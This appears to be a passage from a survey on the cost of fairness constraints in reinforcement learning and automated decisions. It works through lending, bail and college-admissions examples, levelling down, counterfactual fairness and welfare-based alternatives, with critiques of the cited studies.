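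The ratio only makes sense if R* is positive, and it depends on which outcome is assigned zero reward. If a bank earns 100 and loses 10 to a constraint, the ratio is 10%. If the bank first subtracts fixed costs of 80, R* is 20 and the same loss gives a ratio of 50%. Ratios from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### Reading the reward curve

Suppose a bank has 100 majority and 100 minority applicants. It approves 60 majority and 40 minority applicants, and earns 1 on each loan. If it also approved the minority applicants it refuses, it would lose 0.2 on each of ten of them and 0.8 on each of the other 50. The cheapest way to equalize the approval rates is to approve those ten first and then ten of the other 50.

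| Tolerance | Best reward | Price | Gain from loosening by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 or more | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 98 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 90 | 10% | 0.8 |

The last column is the Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalty that a Lagrangian solver adjusts until the policy meets the constraint. At the optimum it is also what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a shadow price, the rate at which the best reward would improve if the constraint were looser. The price of fairness measures the total loss so far, while λ measures the cost of the next small change. The two can differ a lot. At a tolerance of 0.10 the bank has lost only 2%, but the next point of tightening costs four times as much as the last one did. (At a bend like this, any λ between 0.2 and 0.8 is a valid multiplier.)

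When the constraint is linear in the occupancy measure, the best reward is a concave function of the tolerance, so each further tightening costs at least as much as the previous one of the same size. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove this by mixing policies. Take the best policies for two tolerances, ε₁ and ε₂, and choose the first with probability μ. The occupancy measures average, so the mixture's gap is at most the average tolerance and its reward is the average reward. The best policy for the average tolerance must do at least as well:

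$$R^*\big(\mu\varepsilon_1+(1-\mu)\varepsilon_2\big)\ \ge\ \mu R^*(\varepsilon_1)+(1-\mu)R^*(\varepsilon_2).$$

In the example, tossing a coin to choose between the policies for tolerances of 0 and 0.20 earns a reward of 95 with a gap of 0.10, while the best policy for a tolerance of 0.10 earns 98.

Because the curve is concave, a designer can sketch all of it after solving only a few cases. A straight line between two solved points is a lower bound on the rewards between them, and a line through one solved point with slope λ is an upper bound everywhere. At a tolerance of 0, λ is 0.8 per point, so loosening the limit by 20 points can raise the reward by at most 16. The actual gain is 10. This reasoning doesn't hold for equal opportunity based on current qualification, because a mixture of two fair policies may be unfair. In that case, the first small tightening could cause the largest loss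 of reward.

A designer choosing a threshold should look for where the curve is flat and where it bends. A limit on the flat part has no effect on the policy. In one of Balakrishnan and colleagues' health-care simulations, the reward stops rising once the tolerance passes about 3.5. A sharp bend is a natural place to stop tightening the limit. In the bank example, a regulator who thinks that closing the gap by one percentage point is worth 0.5 of the bank's profit should choose 0.10, since tightening the limit to 0.10 costs 0.2 per point and tightening it further costs 0.8. The regulator has to set the 0.5 by moral judgement, because it can't be read from the curve.

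Paternain and colleagues note that penalties and thresholds produce the same set of trade-offs. But one penalty can correspond to a range of thresholds, as with the bank that had to approve at least half of its applicants.

### One round of lending

Jabbari and Wang work out the largest loss of reward that a fairness constraint can cause for a bank lending to two groups, A and B, where A has the higher average score. An applicant's chance of repaying rises with their score and, at a given score, is the same in both groups. As in Liu and colleagues' model, repayment raises the bank's profit and the borrower's score by fixed amounts, default lowers both by fixed amounts, and a refusal changes neither.

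The constraint limits the gap in average scores after lending to α:

$$|\mu_A'-\mu_B'|\le\alpha,\qquad \mu_g'=\mu_g+\sum_x D_g(x)\,\pi_g(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x)],$$

where μ_g is group g's average score before lending, D_g(x) is the share of the group with score x, π_g(x) is their chance of a loan, and Δ(x) is the change in score that a loan brings. This is a signed cost plus the initial gap, so the one-round problem is a linear programme. Applicants fall into four categories:

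| Category | Bank's expected profit | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Profitable and improving | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| 2. Extractive | Zero or positive | Negative |
| 3. Investment | Negative | Zero or positive |
| 4. Unprofitable and degrading | Negative | Negative |

Category 2 is empty under the earlier assumption about break-even points. An unconstrained bank that considers only one round lends only to category 1. The best fair policy also uses cut-offs, but they may differ between the groups.

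Jabbari and Wang define the price as the worst case over all populations, and prove that it approaches 1 as α goes to 0. An example in the spirit of their proof shows why. Everyone in group A has a score of 51 and is certain to repay, and everyone in group B has a score of 50 and repays half the time. Repayment earns the bank 1 and adds 10 points, while default loses 1 and subtracts 10. Lending to all of group A would widen the gap from 1 point to 11. Loans to group B don't change its average score, so they can't offset this. If α is 2, the bank can lend to only 10% of group A, and the price is 90%. (The printed proof sets the loss from a default at 1.1, not 1. Loans to group B then raise its scores slightly, which caps the price at about 95%.)

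The bank in this example complies by withholding good loans from the better-off group. Group B gets nothing out of it.

The loss of reward can be just as large when the groups are nearly identical. Suppose 99% of each group are in category 4 with the same score, and only the remaining 1% differ as before. If the bank lends to everyone in group A who would repay, the gap in average scores grows from 0.01 points to 0.11. With α = 0.02 the bank again loses 90% of its reward, but with α = 0.11 or more it loses none. So for similar groups, the loss is large only if the limit is tiny even compared with the small difference between them, and I don't think a regulator would set such a limit.

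Jabbari and Wang also give conditions under which the price of fairness is lower, but the guarantee is weak. It bounds the price by 1 − e/4, where e measures how much profit group B offers. Because e is below one half, the bound is always above 87.5%.

They calculated the reward lost to the fairness constraint using FICO credit scores for White and Black borrowers, and artificial scores with averages of 80 and 60. The loss falls to zero in both cases once the limit α is loose enough, but the credit-score data need a looser limit than the artificial scores. For some strict limits, no fair policy exists. Searching only over simple cut-offs, with a lottery for borrowers at the cut-off, gave almost the same reward as solving the full linear programme, even when they violated the assumption that rules out extractive loans.

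### When the bank can wait

Lending to category 3 may recover its cost over many rounds. In Jabbari and Wang's simulation, scores go up to 100 and the chance of repayment is proportional to the score. A repaid loan earns the bank 2 and raises the borrower's score by 2 points. The appendix says that after a default the bank loses 2 and the borrower loses 14 points, but those values would make many loans extractive, and the paper says they aren't. The appendix probably swaps the two numbers, with the correct losses being 14 for the bank and 2 points for the borrower.

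With the numbers swapped back, consider an applicant with a score of 70, the average for group B. The bank expects to lose 2.8 on the first loan, but the applicant's score rises by 0.8 points on average. After about 16 rounds the applicant reaches 87.5, where the bank breaks even, and by then it has lost about 26 in total. It recovers that money by about round 34, and after that the applicant is worth nearly 2 per round. (These figures treat the applicant's score as following its average path until it reaches 100.)

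Jabbari and Wang's long-run theorems rely on the fact that an early loss of fixed size becomes negligible as the number of rounds grows. In the first theorem, the bank updates scores after every loan and lends only to people in categories 1 and 3 who have never defaulted, and the price of fairness falls to roughly the probability of default. In the second, the bank makes several loans to each person before updating their score, which evens out bad luck, and the price of fairness falls to zero.

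The theorems assume that every round counts equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bank would never recover its investment in the applicant above, because the discounted total is about −14. With a factor of 0.99, the total would be well above zero. A constraint that forces a bank with a low discount factor to invest can therefore substantially reduce its discounted reward, however long the bank operates.

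The loss of reward is also small because, in the proof, the best unconstrained policy invests in the same people. A bank with unlimited patience finds this profitable anyway, so the constraint stops binding and doesn't reduce reward. The proof therefore isn't evidence that a constraint reduces reward only slightly when it changes a lender's behaviour.

Several assumptions carry the result:

- **Defaults must be rare.** Let β be the amount by which people in categories 1 and 3 contribute more to group A's average score than to group B's. The first theorem requires their chance of default to be at most β divided by a large constant times the maximum score. If β is 10, the maximum is 100 and the constant is 10, that means 1%. But a loan with a 99% chance of repayment loses money only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repaid loan earns. For most loans, category 3 would then be empty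 and there would be nothing to invest in.
- **Success must breed success.** In the first theorem, each repayment must cut the borrower's chance of default to a third or less, and people with the maximum score must never default.
- **Average score changes must be whole numbers.** The second theorem requires the expected change to be a positive integer for every score. As printed, that would rule out category 4 altogether, so it presumably applies only to categories 1 and 3.
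- **α can't be too small.** People in category 4 never get loans, so their scores never improve. In the first theorem, α must be at least β plus the larger of the two groups' contributions from category 4.

The last condition doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose everyone in group A is in categories 1 and 3, while half of group B is in category 4 with an average score of 30. That half contributes 15 points to group B's average, so with β = 10 the theorem should cover any α of at least 25. But once everyone else reaches 100, group A averages 100 and group B averages 65, a gap of 35, and the investment policy violates the limit. The proof leaves out the difference between the shares of each group that can reach the top score. It works if those shares are equal, but a disadvantaged group is likely to have more people in category 4.

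The simulation tests the idea without relying on the assumption about falling defaults, which its repayment probabilities don't satisfy. It follows 1,000,000 people for 100 steps and compares four policies. One maximises immediate profit, and another maximises expected score growth. The other two maximise profit while limiting the gap at each step, one with a tolerance of 0.01 and the other with a tolerance of zero. The growth policy reduced the gap and earned more than the other three.

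That result supports investing, but it doesn't measure how much reward a fairness constraint gives up, because the comparison policies all maximise profit one step at a time and the simulation doesn't include the best long-run policy. In an earlier model, *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), a bank likewise recoups its early losses as a disadvantaged group improves and ends up ahead of a "utility maximizing" policy. No policy could beat one that maximised utility over the whole run, so these comparisons show how much a policy loses by being short-sighted.

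### Prices that persist

In other simulations, the loss of reward from fairness constraints doesn't go away. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), a policy designed for long-term fairness made money over 200 steps, but its earnings stayed below the unfair policy's. Policies that enforced fairness one step at a time lost money overall, so their utility was more than 100% below the unfair policy's. Fairness can't require a reduction that large if refusing everyone is allowed, because refusing everyone satisfies equal opportunity and earns zero.

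Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, model how lending affects who applies, a feedback that Jabbari and Wang leave out. In their simulator, 12,000 men and 12,000 women start with wealth based on census income data. Approvals encourage a group to apply again, and wealthier groups apply more. The learning algorithm takes this response into account. The table shows averages over ten runs at the end of 3,000 episodes.

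| Policy | Profit (millions) | Loss of profit | Gap in average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 7.50 | – | 1,181 |
| Penalises gaps in approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 0.7% | 1,087 |
| Penalises gaps in wealth | 4.91 | 35% | 47 |

Equal opportunity barely reduces the reward here because it changes so little. The approval gap soon fell to 0.01, and λ then dropped to its lowest permitted value. Men still filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. A λ near zero means that loosening the constraint would gain the bank nothing, but there can still be a large gap in something the constraint doesn't measure. The same thing happened to λ for four of the six fairness objectives that Palit and colleagues tried. With the wealth penalty, λ kept changing throughout because the wealth gap tends to reopen.

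Palit and colleagues call the loss of a third of profits modest. Most lenders would probably disagree.

The choice of learning algorithm affected profit even more. A standard algorithm that ignored the population's response earned only 1.09 million without a fairness objective and 1.13 million with equal opportunity, which would be a price of about −4%. This apparent gain, like the earlier ones, must come from training rather than the constraint, and it is well within the variation between runs. The 0.7% in the table is also only a rough estimate.

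### Does a short-run loss predict a long-run loss?

*Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to be cautious about estimating a fairness rule's long-run cost from a short trial. It studies a planner who can help M out of N people at each step. A person who gets help gains f in welfare on average, and a person who doesn't loses g. The gain f is larger for better-off people, and the loss g is larger for worse-off people. A Rawlsian policy helps whoever has the least. A utilitarian policy, in the paper's sense, helps whoever would benefit most right now.

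Let f⁺ be the largest average gain, and let g⁻ and g⁺ be the smallest and largest average losses, the same for everyone. Wu and colleagues prove that average welfare eventually grows at these rates per step:

$$\text{Rawlsian: }\ \frac{M}{N}f^{+}-\frac{N-M}{N}\,g^{-},\qquad \text{utilitarian: }\ \frac{M}{N}f^{+}-\frac{N-M}{N}\,g^{+}.$$

Suppose the planner can help one person in ten at each step, gains range from 20 to 30, and losses range from 1 to 2. The utilitarian policy ends up helping the same person at every step. That person gains 30 while the other nine lose 2 each, so average welfare rises by 1.2 per step. The Rawlsian policy does worse early on because the poorest people gain least from help, but it gradually lifts everyone to the level where gains are largest and losses smallest, and average welfare then rises by 2.1 per step.

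The result depends on a "survival condition". With these uniform bounds, the condition holds when the smallest possible gain from the budget exceeds the largest possible combined loss among everyone else. In the example, the gain is 20 and the combined loss is 9 × 2 = 18. Under an opposite "ruin condition", where no policy can stop people's welfare from collapsing, the utilitarian policy does at least as well in the long run. If losses don't depend on how well off people are, the two policies do equally well.

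Wu and colleagues also ran simulations of 206 people, whose starting incomes came from grouped US survey data, but the researchers generated the gains and losses themselves. The Rawlsian policies fell behind the utilitarian ones at first and overtook them after a few hundred steps.

A trial of ten or even a hundred steps would therefore have picked the wrong policy. But choosing people at random gives the same long-run growth as the Rawlsian policy under the survival condition, so the benefit comes from spreading help around rather than giving it to the neediest. The utilitarian policy looks only one step ahead, so this is another comparison in which the policy that does worse is short-sighted.

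The evidence is also indirect, because Wu and colleagues compare fixed rules for a welfare planner rather than comparing a profit-maximiser with and without a constraint. Still, the models in this section show that the short-run loss of reward can be misleadingly high or low. In Jabbari and Wang's model, a large initial loss can disappear. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, the loss from equal opportunity soon falls to almost nothing because the constraint no longer restrains the bank, and a constraint that did close the wealth gap would reduce reward far more.

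### The price of fairer bail decisions

In bail decisions, the reward is usually something the public cares about, such as safety. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) used data from Broward County, Florida, to measure how fairness constraints affect public safety. It found that meeting common fairness definitions could substantially reduce safety, while optimising for safety alone could produce stark racial disparities.

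In a case study, Balakrishnan and colleagues used records connected with COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They tried three limits on the effect of race and compared the reward and the gap in detention rates under each. The policy based on unawareness, which doesn't use race as an input, reduced the gap the most but also lost the most reward.

This ordering doesn't show which approach is more efficient. We would expect the policy that reduced the detention gap most to lose the most reward, even if every approach lay on the same curve of reward against detention gap. A fair comparison would adjust the other limits until they produced the same gap, then compare the rewards. The size of the loss also depends partly on θ, a parameter of the reward function that the designer chooses.

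### Who bears the loss?

The price of fairness measures only the decision-maker's loss. In the example with the reward curve, moving from a tolerance of 0.10 to exact parity lowers the bank's reward by 8 and gives ten more people a loan. The price is 8 whether the loans help or harm the borrowers. If each loan is worth 2 to the borrower, the borrowers gain 20, and the bank and borrowers together are better off by 12. If these borrowers often default and each ends up worse off by 1, the bank and borrowers together lose 18.

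A fairness constraint may also greatly reduce reward without benefiting anyone. In Jabbari and Wang's one-round example, the bank gives up 90% of its profit, most of group A goes without loans that would have helped them, and group B is no better off.

Palit and colleagues' results are more encouraging for borrowers. When the bank penalised gaps in wealth, almost everyone eventually got a loan, whereas under the equal-opportunity objectives 15% to 26% of each group never did. The bank lost a third of its profits, but many more people got credit. However, in their simulator a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so a loan can never hurt a borrower. If defaults lowered borrowers' wealth or credit scores, as they do in Liu and colleagues' model, some of the people who gained access might have been better off without a loan.

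## Can a policy meet the constraint and still be worse for everyone?

A decision-maker can close a gap between two groups by giving the worse-off group more or by giving the better-off group less. The second is called levelling down, and a profit-maximising bank will do it whenever it is cheaper.

Suppose a bank has 100 majority and 100 minority applicants. It would earn 1 on each of 60 majority and 40 minority applicants, and lose 3 on each of the others. If a regulator requires equal approval rates, the bank will refuse 20 profitable majority applicants, which costs it 20, rather than approve 20 more minority applicants, which would cost it 60.

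| Policy | Majority loans | Minority loans | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Equal approval rates | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Feasible alternative | 60 | 45 | 85 |

The alternative restores the 20 majority loans, which earns 20, and spends 15 of that on five extra minority loans. Both groups get more loans and the bank earns more, so the policy with equal approval rates is strongly Pareto dominated. The alternative leaves a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups' approval rates, so the regulator's rule forbids it.

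Allowing some gap between the groups doesn't solve the problem. If the regulator allows a gap of 10 points, the bank approves 50 majority and 40 minority applicants and earns 90. Approving 60 and 43 would earn 91 and give both groups more loans, but the gap would be too large. Every tolerance tight enough to affect this bank similarly rules out a policy that would be better for everyone. But if the extra minority loans lost only 0.5 each, the bank would close the gap by making them, and neither group would lose any loans.

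Satija and colleagues give an example in which levelling down is the only option. Two kinds of agent, circles and diamonds, cross a grid of four rooms to reach a gold star as quickly as possible. Both start at similar distances from the star, but diamonds often slip while circles always move as intended, so circles arrive sooner under the ordinary optimal policy. The fairness constraint requires similar travel times, and the best fair policy sends the circles on a slightly longer route without helping the diamonds.

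Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their method penalises the best-performing group, and they warn against using it where that kind of fairness is unsuitable. They suggest that a designer could instead spend resources to change the environment so that the slower group does better. Learning would then be much harder, because each change to the environment could make the algorithm's past experience obsolete.

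### A government that subsidises nobody

Levelling down also appeared in Balakrishnan and colleagues' one-step simulation, in which a government decides whether to subsidise citizens' health care. The unconstrained policy subsidised men. As the researchers tightened the fairness threshold, the government ended up denying the subsidy to everyone, which left men worse off without helping women.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also compared five fairness criteria, and several led to the same levelling down. In the text, they say that group outcome fairness and individual procedural fairness avoided it, but in a figure caption they exempt only group outcome fairness. A limit on outcomes can prevent this kind of levelling down if the groups' benefits would still differ when nobody got a subsidy.

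The reward function in the preprint can't explain these results. It says that a subsidy changes the government's reward by

$$-5(1-G)-3(1-E)-7(1-H),$$

where G, E and H are attributes of the citizen, coded 0 or 1, and G is gender. This is never positive, so a government without any constraint would already do best by subsidising nobody. Reversing the signs wouldn't help. Subsidies would then never reduce the reward, and the government could equalise subsidy rates by subsidising everyone.

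The code doesn't settle the question either. In November 2025, the final code was still listed in the project's repository as going public "very soon". Balakrishnan and colleagues also write in the repository that denying subsidies to everyone was unexpected behaviour. The mechanism is plausible, since it is the same as in the bank example, but nobody can reproduce the study from the printed formula.

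### When does the worse-off group lose?

In the examples so far, the worse-off group neither gains nor loses from the constraint. There is a general reason it doesn't lose. A binding parity constraint works like a bonus of λ for each unit of benefit to the worse-off group and an equal penalty for each unit of benefit to the better-off group, and a bonus can't make it optimal to give the worse-off group less.

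*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) proves this for a single round of lending. It also shows that everyone in the worse-off group who would have received a loan without the constraint still receives one. The argument about bonuses extends to repeated decisions if three conditions hold: the benefit is an ordinary additive reward, the groups don't compete for a shared budget, and the policy can treat them differently.

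The protection can fail when one rule has to serve both groups. Hu and Chen studied a classifier of this kind and found that a stricter limit on the gap in welfare can make both groups worse off. Hiding information can also backfire. Ben-Porat and colleagues cite a study by Doleac and Hansen of US "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from seeing applicants' criminal records. The study found that these policies reduced minority applicants' chances of getting a job.

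The worse-off group can also lose if the constraint measures the wrong benefit. In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, two groups each contain three equally common types of borrower. The chances of repaying are 75%, 75% and 25% in one group, and 100%, 0% and 0% in the other. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 2, so the bank lends only to types with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. With 300 people in each group, the first group gets 200 loans and the second gets 100.

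If everyone values a loan equally, the second group is worse off. But all of its good borrowers get loans, compared with 150 of 175 (86%) in the first group, so the second group counts as favoured under equal opportunity. The cheapest way for the bank to comply is to refuse about 14 of the second group's 100 good borrowers.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the regulator's measure and people's actual benefits agree on which group is worse off. Their proof assumes that a loan never harms a borrower on average. They say this assumption can be relaxed, but the earlier example of a bank with 400 majority and 100 minority applicants contradicts them. In that example, the minority was worse off in both loans and score gains, but equal approval rates still lowered its average score.

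*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups and can leave all groups worse off. How often this happens probably depends on the type of constraint. Requiring parity in a well-chosen benefit, while allowing separate rules for each group, protects the worse-off group from losing that benefit, but constraints on what a policy may take into account do not.

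### Causal fairness in college admissions

The best-known result about harmful constraints concerns causal fairness criteria. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) models a college that can admit a fixed share of applicants and sees only their race and test score. In the model, race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation and test scores. Preparation also affects test scores and the chance of graduating.

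The people with a stake in admissions value each admitted applicant at

$$u(x)=\Pr(\text{graduates if admitted}\mid x)+\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{target group}],$$

where the target group is one that higher education has historically underrepresented. They may disagree about λ, the value of diversity, but nobody has a negative λ. If one policy produces more graduates and also admits more of the target group than another, they all prefer it.

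Nilforoshan and colleagues computed the best policy for 100,000 simulated applicants under each of several causal criteria, with λ = 1/4. In every case, some other policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

They then prove that, for almost every possible population, any policy that exactly satisfies counterfactual equalised odds is strongly Pareto dominated. This criterion requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who wouldn't. The theorem also covers path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness, under some technical conditions.

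The proof is roughly a counting argument. A policy that isn't dominated has to use a cut-off for each group, so with two groups the college chooses two numbers. Filling all the places determines one of them, and equal admission rates among future graduates determine the other. Equal rates among future non-graduates are a third condition, and the college has no cut-off left to adjust to meet it. The condition can still hold by coincidence, but a slight change in the population would break it. "Almost every" means that such coincidences have probability zero if we draw the population at random from any smooth distribution.

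This counting argument doesn't apply to demographic parity or equal opportunity, because each adds only one condition. Counterfactual predictive parity also adds only one, requiring that equal shares of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted. An undominated policy can sometimes satisfy it, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that none can in a common type of case where the target group has a lower average graduation rate.

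### Why counterfactual fairness can require a lottery

In the admissions model, counterfactual fairness forces the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of race or test score. The proof starts with the applicant x* who has the highest chance. Suppose x* belongs to group A. If x* had belonged to group B, their score might have been different, so the criterion requires

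$$d(x^*)=\sum_{x\text{ in }B} d(x)\,\Pr(\text{counterfactual self is }x\mid x^*),$$

where d(x) is the chance of admission. The right-hand side is an average of chances that can't exceed d(x*). If every score in group B is possible for the counterfactual self, the average can equal the maximum only if everyone in group B has that same maximum chance. Everyone in group A must then have it too, since their chances must equal an average over group B.

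If the college also knows applicants' ages, and race doesn't affect age, it may give different chances to people of different ages. It still can't use the test score.

To see how much a lottery can lose, suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a total of 100 places at a college, and B is the target group. Strong applicants graduate 90% of the time and weak ones 40%. Group A has 60 strong applicants and group B has 40.

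| Policy | Expected graduates | Admitted from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for everyone | 65 | 50 |
| Demographic parity | 85 | 50 |
| Feasible alternative | 82.5 | 55 |

The alternative admits 45 strong applicants from group A, and 40 strong and 15 weak applicants from group B. It beats the lottery on both measures. Under demographic parity the college can fill 90 of its places with strong applicants, and no policy does better on both measures.

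The lottery result depends heavily on how uncertain people's counterfactual scores are. If belonging to the other group would change everyone's score by the same amount, the college can use cut-offs that differ by that amount, as in the example of Nancy's admissions test. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform shifts unrealistic. The methods for counterfactually fair reinforcement learning avoid the lottery because their assumptions about noise give each person one counterfactual score rather than a range.

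### What changes with a tolerance or repeated decisions?

The theorems cover exact constraints on a single decision. A loose enough tolerance permits any policy, so dominance must eventually disappear, but the tolerance required can be large.

In the admissions example, suppose that if an applicant's group were changed, whether they are strong or weak would be drawn again at random, using the other group's rates. Suppose also that each applicant's chance of admission may differ from its counterfactual average by up to 5 percentage points. All the chances must then be close to 50%, and the best permitted policy produces only about 67 graduates, compared with 65 for the lottery. Every permitted policy remains dominated until the tolerance reaches about 45 points.

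A tolerance helps much more if counterfactual scores stay close to actual ones. Suppose an applicant's score in the other group would be one point lower, the same or one point higher, with equal probability. An exact constraint still leads to a lottery, because small steps connect all the scores. But with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the college can raise the chance of admission from 0 to 100% over a ten-point range of scores. The chance then differs from its counterfactual average by at most about 3.3 percentage points.

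When decisions are repeated, the one-shot result applies to each round separately if one year's admissions don't affect later applicants. If they do, the theorem no longer applies directly, because a policy that looks wasteful this year might improve the schools that next year's applicants attend. The counting argument probably still works for exact constraints, because raising λ from zero traces out a single curve of undominated policies, however many rounds there are, and policies that satisfy two independent equations usually won't lie on that curve. Delayed benefits alone don't favour the constraint, because an unconstrained planner can also take them into account.

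The result also applies only to people who judge admissions by graduates and diversity in the way assumed, so a policy that is "worse for everyone" in this sense can still be better for some applicants. In the example, weak applicants from group A have a 50% chance of admission under the lottery and none under the alternative, so they would prefer the lottery. With a fixed number of places, no policy can admit more people from both groups than another policy that fills every place.

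### Rights and unfair goals

Someone might reply that fairness constraints protect rights, and that rights may limit what a college can do even when violating them would produce better results. A person who thinks race should never influence admission isn't choosing a value of λ, so Pareto dominance under preferences described by λ doesn't refute their view.

This reply seems weaker as a defence of counterfactual fairness than of a constraint that forbids only the direct path from race to the decision. Under that narrower constraint, the college can still admit people by test score, which fits a familiar idea of equal treatment. Counterfactual fairness can require a lottery, and few people who defend a right to equal treatment would say that it requires one.

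*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2026) raises the separate problem that the goal itself may be unfair. In its example, an employer wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on how well and how many hours employees work. Parental leave reduces those hours, so the employer benefits from guessing which applicants will take it. An EU directive prohibits treating workers less favourably for taking such leave. But screening out applicants who seem likely to take it still satisfies counterfactual fairness, because future leave doesn't affect anything in a job application.

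A fairness constraint can also produce strange results when the policy's goal is unfair. Suppose a college wants to admit only members of one group, whose abilities vary less than the other group's. Equalised odds with respect to ability requires the college to treat applicants of equal ability alike. The college then does best by admitting applicants of middling ability, where its favoured group is most common, and rejecting the most able.

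Jørgensen and colleagues propose changing the goal instead. Someone first decides which features legitimately matter, such as quality of work. The goal is fair if a decision-maker who already knew those features would gain nothing by also learning the protected attribute. For the employer, they replace hours worked with the difference between an applicant's hours and the average for people with the same leave status. (If hours don't otherwise depend on quality, this makes the expected value of every hire zero, so the employer would also need to add the overall average back.)

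They discuss Nilforoshan and colleagues' results and mostly agree with the criticism of constraints. In a simulation, they apply their method to 100,000 applicants for 50,000 university places, treating mathematics test scores as the feature that legitimately matters. The method is equivalent to giving minority applicants a bonus of 0.07. Minority admissions rise from 11,057 to 13,114, while the number of graduates falls only from 25,670 to 25,573.

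The bonus plays the same role as λ, so this is a principled way to choose among the policies that Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend. However, the moral judgement then lies in choosing which features are legitimate, just as in individual fairness it lies in choosing the distance. If the mathematics test is biased, treating its score as legitimate builds that bias into the goal.

### Maximising welfare instead

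Another response is to optimise for the outcomes people want. In *Learning to be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2022), stakeholders state their preferences over outcomes, such as lending to people who will repay while keeping lending rates similar across neighbourhoods. An algorithm then searches for the policy that best satisfies those preferences. This makes similar lending rates one aim among several rather than a strict requirement.

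To distribute returns fairly among groups, the designer can maximise a welfare function such as maximin (the lowest return), the Gini function or Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the returns). The table compares these functions for four invented policies. The Gini function here gives a weight of 3/4 to the lower return and 1/4 to the higher one.

| Policy | Group 1's return | Group 2's return | Average | Nash | Gini | Minimum |
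|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 2 | **7** | 4.9 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 6 | **5.7** | **5** | 4 |
| R | 5 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.7 | 4.6 | **4.5** |
| S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An exact parity constraint would require S, but none of the welfare functions selects it. A welfare function that increases whenever any group's return increases can never select a dominated policy. Maximin doesn't quite have this property. In the four-rooms grid, its value doesn't depend on how fast the circles travel as long as they arrive no later than the diamonds, so the designer needs a second rule to break ties.

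In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2022) propose four axioms for a fair objective and show that only Nash welfare satisfies them all. Nash welfare has the practical advantage of selecting the same policy even if one group's returns are measured in different units. Its disadvantage is that it is zero whenever any group gets nothing, whatever the others get.

Siddique and colleagues (2020) adapted standard reinforcement-learning methods to such objectives. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) shows why the objectives need different methods. Suppose one action gives 1 to Ann, another gives 1 to Ben, and the same choice comes up in every round. Maximin over expected returns requires choosing each action half the time, so the best memoryless policy must randomise.

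The best policy also depends on where the process starts. Suppose Ann receives a reward of 1 before the repeated choice begins, and γ = 0.9. If p is the probability of favouring Ann in each later round, her expected return is 1 + 9p and Ben's is 9(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 0.44. If Ben had received the early reward instead, p would be about 0.56, even though the choice is made in the same state.

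A planner who recalculates after the early reward without counting it would switch to 0.5. The designer can prevent this by recording past benefits in the state, but that increases the number of states. Policies that satisfy a constraint on expected totals can also require randomisation and depend on the starting state, so neither feature is a reason to prefer constraints.

Learning is harder too. Policy iteration, a common method, improves the current policy while treating later rewards as fixed. If the current policy always favours Ann, the method switches to always favouring Ben, then switches back, and for γ of at least 0.5 it never settles. Exploration can also miss good compromises. If a third action gives 2/3 to each person, it is the best choice under maximin, but an algorithm that explores separately for Ann and for Ben may hardly try it. Cousins and colleagues give an algorithm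 that, with high probability, takes only a polynomial number of exploratory actions and otherwise follows nearly optimal policies.

### Minimum benefits instead of equal benefits

A regulator usually can't make a bank maximise social welfare, but it can require a minimum benefit for each group. This minimum is a linear constraint, like the reward floors in Eaton and colleagues' work on overlapping groups. In the bank example, if each group must have an approval rate of at least 45%, the bank approves 60 majority and 45 minority applicants, the feasible alternative from the first table.

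When the constraint sets a minimum benefit for each group, the decision-maker's best policy can't be worse for everyone than some alternative. An alternative that was better for every group and for the decision-maker would also meet the minimums and earn more reward, so the decision-maker would already have chosen it. This argument also holds for repeated decisions. It fails for parity constraints because a policy that is better for everyone may have a larger gap between groups, and the constraint may then rule it out.

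Maximin is closely related to a required minimum, since it finds the highest minimum that every group can reach. But it leaves out the decision-maker's reward unless the designer adds it. Applied to approval rates alone, it would make the bank approve everyone and lose 200. With a required minimum, the bank can maximise profit once it has met the requirement. The regulator has to know roughly what is achievable to avoid setting the minimum too low. A minimum of 30%, for example, would change nothing here.

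Extra loans can harm borrowers who default, so the benefit must also be measured well. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) addresses this by combining three aims in the reward: the decision-maker's utility, the groups' qualifications and a small difference between those qualifications. With suitable settings, the method is guaranteed to respect a "no-harm" principle.

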